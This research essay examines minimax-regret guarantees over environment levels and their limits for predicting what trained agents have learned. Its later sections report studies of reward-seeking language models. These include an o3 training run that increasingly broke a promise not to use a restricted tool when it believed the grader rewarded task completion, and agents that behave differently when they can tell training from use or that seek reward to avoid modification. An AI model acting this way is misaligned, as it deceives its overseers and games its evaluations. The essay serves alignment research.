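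Minimax regret protects against every deployment distribution, but only "within the specified level space," as Abdel Sadek and colleagues put it. The designer chooses that space. The cheese maze has 5.3 × 10⁵⁴ levels, and none of them contains two pieces of cheese or a cat. The theorem implies nothing about how the mouse would behave in a maze that did, because V(π; θ) is undefined when θ is outside Θ.

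We can extend the bound crudely. Suppose a share u of deployment situations lies outside Θ, and an episode's discounted reward is always between 0 and 1. A policy that sees its level and is within ε of minimax regret then loses at most

(1 − u)ε + u

With ε = 0.02 and u = 0.05, the bound is 0.069. But we can't determine u by testing on levels from Θ, since all of those levels are inside Θ.

The obvious fix is to make Θ larger, which should make u smaller. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that designers can already train agents in a very wide range of situations, using simulators or world models (networks that learn to predict how an environment responds and can then be used in its place). However, every new kind of level also needs a correct reward, and the stranger the level, the less likely it is that anyone has checked its reward.

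### When the reward is wrong in a rare level

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in the same rare levels where their guarantee depends on correct rewards. If so, a designer who searches for high regret will keep returning to levels with faulty rewards, as with the program that mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner.

Mistakes in the reward affect ordinary training much less than minimax regret training. If the reward is wrong in one training level out of 1,000, a mouse that goes to the cheese everywhere loses at most 0.001 of its mean value. Minimax regret does not weight levels by how common they are, so it finds rare mistakes in the reward as well as rare counterexamples.

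In theory, if the policy sees θ, the bound holds in each level separately, so faulty rewards in some levels don't stop the policy from doing what the designer wants in the others. If faulty levels make up a share ρ of deployment, the true loss is at most (1 − ρ)ε + ρ. But the policy in this argument is a lookup table with an independent entry for each level. Training a neural network to go to the corner in one maze can also change what it does in similar mazes, and the tuple has no element that describes this effect.

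Small errors in the written reward are less serious. If the written reward misstates the value of every policy by at most δ in every level, a policy within ε of minimax regret under the written reward is within ε + 2δ of the best under the true one. The 2δ arises because the written reward can overstate the policy's value by δ and understate the best alternative's value by δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.04.

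Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could handle large errors by treating the true goal itself as underspecified in rare levels. A method could do this by listing the goals the designer might have meant and judging a policy by its largest regret under any of them. In the earlier level where the mouse starts ten steps from the corner and eight steps from the cheese, those goals could be reaching the corner and reaching the cheese.

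| What the mouse does | Regret if the goal is the cheese | Regret if the goal is the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner and stays | 0.932 | 0 |
| Goes straight to the cheese, which ends the episode | 0 | 0.914 |
| Visits the corner, then goes to the cheese | 0.170 | 0 |

Of these three plans, the detour is the safest for a designer who doesn't know which goal is right. But it is wasteful if the goal was the cheese, and it offers no protection if the intended goal isn't on the list.

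### One policy, several possible goals

Two mice that make the same moves after every history in every level have the same policy, even if they work very differently inside. This does no harm within Θ, because they earn the same reward in every level. But it is a problem when we want to predict what each mouse would do outside Θ.

Friedl and colleagues describe an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. While the instruments work, the goals "report the reading" and "report the wind" lead to the same answers. If the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, a system that reports the wind will rely on the other measurements, provided it knows about the fault, while one that reports the reading will keep answering "no wind." Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from possible changes in the environment to policies, so by their definition these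 were two different agents even before the gauge jammed. The definition still describes behavior, but it includes behavior in circumstances that haven't arisen.

Even then, we wouldn't know which agent training will produce. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a simple form of training that runs many copies of a model, carries those whose actions earn reward into the next round and drops the rest. Suppose 90% of the copies initially seek the corner and 10% seek the cheese, and each group's share grows in proportion to the reward it earns. If the cheese is always in the corner, both groups earn the same reward, so apart from chance the split stays at its starting value of 90 to 10.

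Now suppose that 1% of levels have the cheese elsewhere, so that corner-seekers earn 0.99 for every 1 that cheese-seekers earn. The odds in favor of cheese-seeking grow by a factor of 1/0.99 per round, so the two groups become equal in size after about 219 rounds. If cheese-seekers had started at one in 1,000, it would have taken 688 rounds. Which group is larger at the end of training therefore depends on the share of levels that distinguish the two goals, the length of training and the initial share of cheese-seekers, but the formal model includes only the first.

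Researchers have begun to study the other two. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the research group Geodesic examines how a language model's tendencies before reinforcement learning affect what it learns. One effect its toy model illustrates is "rich-get-richer" dynamics, where an early advantage tends to grow. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that reward can only evaluate behavior the model tries. If a model would try a better strategy once in a million episodes and trains for 100,000, it has about a 90% chance of never trying that strategy. The formal model still includes the strategy in the set of policies it maximizes over.

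Inductive bias can also have good effects. In one experiment, OpenAI added a small amount of data encouraging beneficial traits to a language model's reinforcement learning. The model became more truthful and more open to correction. It also improved on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of deception and of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The improvements extended to domains, tasks and grading methods outside training, even when the trait data came from a single domain. A theorem about policies that can behave independently in each level gives no reason to expect this generalization.

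### An agent that seeks whatever its grader rewards

In the cheese maze, the reward depends on where the mouse stands. For many language-model tasks, it comes from a *grader*, a person or an automated process that scores what the model does. The formal reward function records only the score. *Alignment by Socialization* deliberately makes the same simplification. Its "reward frequency" is how often each action earns reward in each situation, and it leaves out who evaluates the agent and by what criteria.

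Suppose an agent aims for whatever its grader rewards. Let V_grade(π; θ) be the expected discounted grade of policy π in level θ. The training reward is the grade, so a policy that maximizes V_grade has a training regret of 0 in every level. This holds for any Θ, so adding levels doesn't create regret. Improving the grader changes which behavior earns the best grade, but the agent switches to that behavior and its regret stays at 0.

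This conclusion is an inference from the definitions, and it assumes that the agent correctly judges what earns a high grade. It doesn't show that training will produce such an agent, or that the agent would necessarily do harm. If the grader is right in every level of Θ, maximizing the grade is also optimal for the true goal. The optimal behavior for the two goals can differ only where the grader is wrong or absent.

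In levels where the grader is wrong, the reward is the mistaken grade, as with the engineer who misjudged code, so training there favors the reward-seeker. This breaks the assumption that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels. The assumption fails in every such level, because for this proxy a distinguishing level is by definition one where some behavior with the best possible grade isn't what the designer wants. A designer could correct the mistakes one by one, but each corrected level would stop distinguishing the two aims. The impossibility theorem for honest reporting has the same source.

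### Testing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for this aim in language models. The paper defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. By this definition, a model that earns high rewards out of habit, without representing the grader, isn't reward-seeking.

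The method changes the model's beliefs and checks whether its behavior follows:

1. The researchers generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and some other authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might prefer one way of building a list in Python, while users prefer another.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
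3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each uses the first style.

The second authority is essential. If the documents mentioned only the grader, a model trying to please users might infer that users liked the same style and switch to it to please them.

The researchers first tested the method on three models, each trained to please either the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which authority each model had learned to please. They then applied it to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged across 14 coding evaluations, the model favored the grader more as training went on, while its choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

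The most striking result is about honesty. A model promises its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without the tool. The table shows how often the model breaks its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

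In both cases, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early model and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. The late model was honest when it believed honesty would earn reward, so testing it with a grader that rewards honesty would have been very misleading.

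No level in Θ can quite reproduce this experiment, because the researchers changed the agent, not the environment. They could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, which would have made it part of θ. But the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), warns that a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognize it as a test. gpt-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

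The evidence is limited because the main measurements cover coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to vary with context. They also can't rule out that some feature of the documents favored one authority over another. In the early model, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. The effect also may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against treating reward-seeking as an automatic consequence of reinforcement learning.

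### Could more varied training make it worse?

More varied levels can correct a corner-seeking mouse, but they might also make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. *Physics of RL* proposes this and explores it in a mathematical toy model, where enough diversity makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it starts out very rare.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed at each kind of task either through a habit specific to that kind or through a general strategy of predicting what the grader will reward. Every round of training on a task strengthens both the relevant habit and the general strategy by 10%. The general strategy starts at one thousandth the strength of each habit.

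With 200 rounds on a single kind of task, the habit for that task and the general strategy grow equally, so the general strategy stays 1,000 times weaker. With 100 rounds on each of two kinds, each habit grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰ and the general strategy grows by 1.1²⁰⁰. The general strategy is then about 14 times as strong as either habit, though neither approach ever received more reward than the other. The numbers are arbitrary, and the result depends on assuming that a strategy strengthened in one kind of task becomes equally strong in all of them. A general strategy of pursuing the designer's true goal would gain in the same way, so variety alone doesn't favor reward-seeking over pursuing that goal.

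In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues study more generally how traits spread during training. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They argue that measuring these pressures gives researchers common ground for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. They also tested the framework on real training runs.

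The o3 results compare earlier and later stages of one run rather than narrower and broader training, so they don't test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL*. A direct test would hold the amount of training constant and vary only the number of task types. If the hypothesis is right, designers face a tradeoff, because a broader Θ rules out many narrow proxies but makes a broad proxy more competitive.

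### When the agent can tell training from use

We can represent an agent that can tell training from use by adding a parameter d to each level, with d = 0 in training and d = 1 in use. As in the earlier example of scored and unscored episodes, an agent that sees d can do anything when d = 1 without losing training reward. Adding d requires no change to the tuple, but it breaks the assumption that the designer can train in every distinguishing level.

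Usually the difference is only partly visible. Suppose some cue, such as a real customer's name, appears in a share α of training episodes and a share β of deployment episodes. An agent that misbehaves only when it sees the cue loses at most α in training but up to β in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyze the same shift from rare to common distinguishing levels, with misplaced cheese as the cue. A designer can include the cue in more training episodes until α equals β.

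That gets harder when the agent can combine cues. If ten independent cues each appear in half of the training episodes and in nearly every episode in use, only one training episode in 1,024 has all ten. An agent that misbehaves only when it sees all ten would lose less than 0.001 in training. Matching each cue's frequency isn't enough, because the frequencies of the combinations have to match too.

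Whether training produces such an agent also depends on inductive bias. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers language models trained on several objectives in turn. It proposes that the result depends on how easily the model can tell the training environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to use the same internal mechanisms in all of them. One possible result is a *conditional policy*, which behaves differently depending on which environment it seems to be in.

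Hiding the difference from the agent would prevent this, but *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes how trying to hide it could backfire. Current models that seek high scores tend to satisfy automated graders to the letter without much attention to the point of the task, but this habit seems partly confined to work they expect an automated grader to judge. If developers removed a model's general knowledge about graders, the habit might survive and spread to work for people. Puria considers this scenario possible but not the most likely, and is more favorable to removing knowledge of specific training environments.

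### Acting now to shape a later model

An agent might also plan beyond the current episode. If it expects training to change it, or to shape a later model, it could choose its actions in training to influence the result.

A policy's value includes only the rewards within an episode. Training happens between episodes, outside the POMDP. If an agent's behavior depends on how training will change it, the POMDP would have to include training to account for that behavior.

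Suppose one training episode remains, and the cheese is not in the corner. If a corner-seeking mouse goes to the corner, training permanently turns it into a cheese-seeker. If it goes to the cheese, it stays a corner-seeker and can visit the corner in every episode after training. Let a visit to the corner now be worth 1, and let each later episode count for a fraction δ of the one before. Going to the cheese is then worth δ + δ² + …, or δ/(1 − δ), which is greater than 1 whenever δ is above one half. A mouse that cared only about the current episode would go to the corner whatever the value of δ.

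In the training episode, the mouse that goes to the cheese for this reason has no regret under the true goal and behaves exactly like a mouse that wants the cheese. Højmark and colleagues call the corresponding behavior toward a grader *instrumental* reward-seeking, in which the model pursues approval to protect another objective, for example by avoiding modification. A *terminal* reward-seeker values approval for its own sake. Their measurement doesn't separate the two, because both follow the grader while it has power over them. The instrumental kind has no reason to continue once the grader loses that power.

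Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a wider group of motivations, some of which are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode. The mouse in this example has a goal that extends beyond the episode, so evidence against classic reward-seeking doesn't rule out a motivation like the mouse's.

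The example assumes that the mouse can protect its aim by acting against it, which may be false. In the framework Puria uses, highly rewarded behavior strengthens whatever motivation produced it. The plan succeeds if training strengthens the mouse's plan to protect the corner goal, but if training mostly strengthens the tendency to go to the cheese, the mouse may become a cheese-seeker anyway. The outcome depends on how each update changes the network, which isn't part of Θ, the transitions or the reward.

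### Does a model of environments need a model of minds?

A defender of the formalism can reply that Dennis and colleagues introduced it to say what can vary in an environment and to study how to choose levels, not to describe minds. We don't need to know what goal a policy has, or whether it has one, to claim that it loses at most ε in any level of Θ. Leaving goals out also avoids arguments about whether networks really have them. This seems to us a sound defense of the definitions and theorems.

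The formalism is less convincing as an explanation of what an agent has learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate minimax regret with an adversary that moves the cheese "until the agent internalizes the correct goal," but their theorem only bounds the agent's loss in each level. A mouse that seeks the cheese, one that seeks a correct grader's approval and one that is protecting some other aim can all meet that bound.

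Researchers who want to distinguish these mice can extend the model, but each addition requires information that levels and rewards don't provide.

| To represent | Add to the model | Someone must then find out |
|---|---|---|
| a grader that can be wrong | a grade separate from the true goal | where the grader errs |
| what the agent believes | a second model of the environment, from the agent's point of view | what the agent's beliefs are |
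| why training selects one policy | a rule that turns a starting point and a training history into probabilities for policies | how often repeated runs produce each policy |
| effects on later versions | the agent's weights as part of the state, and training updates as part of the transitions | how updates change the agent, and what it values beyond the episode |

Friedl and colleagues' causal diagrams already provide the first two. Brown and Young frame the third as finding a map from a training pipeline to the preferences it produces, and their model of colored shapes is one such map for small mazes. Trait Selection Decomposition addresses the same need for larger models by tracking traits instead of whole policies. The fourth would be a decision process in which each step is an entire training episode. This process is easy to write down, but for a large network its state would include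 billions of weights, so any usable version would have to summarize them.

If we add goals and beliefs to the formalism and can choose both freely, we can explain any behavior after the fact. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want cheese, or it might want to reach the corner and believe that the cheese is there. The additions make predictions only if something other than the behavior itself constrains them, so it matters that Højmark and colleagues changed their models' beliefs directly and checked the method on models whose aims they already knew.
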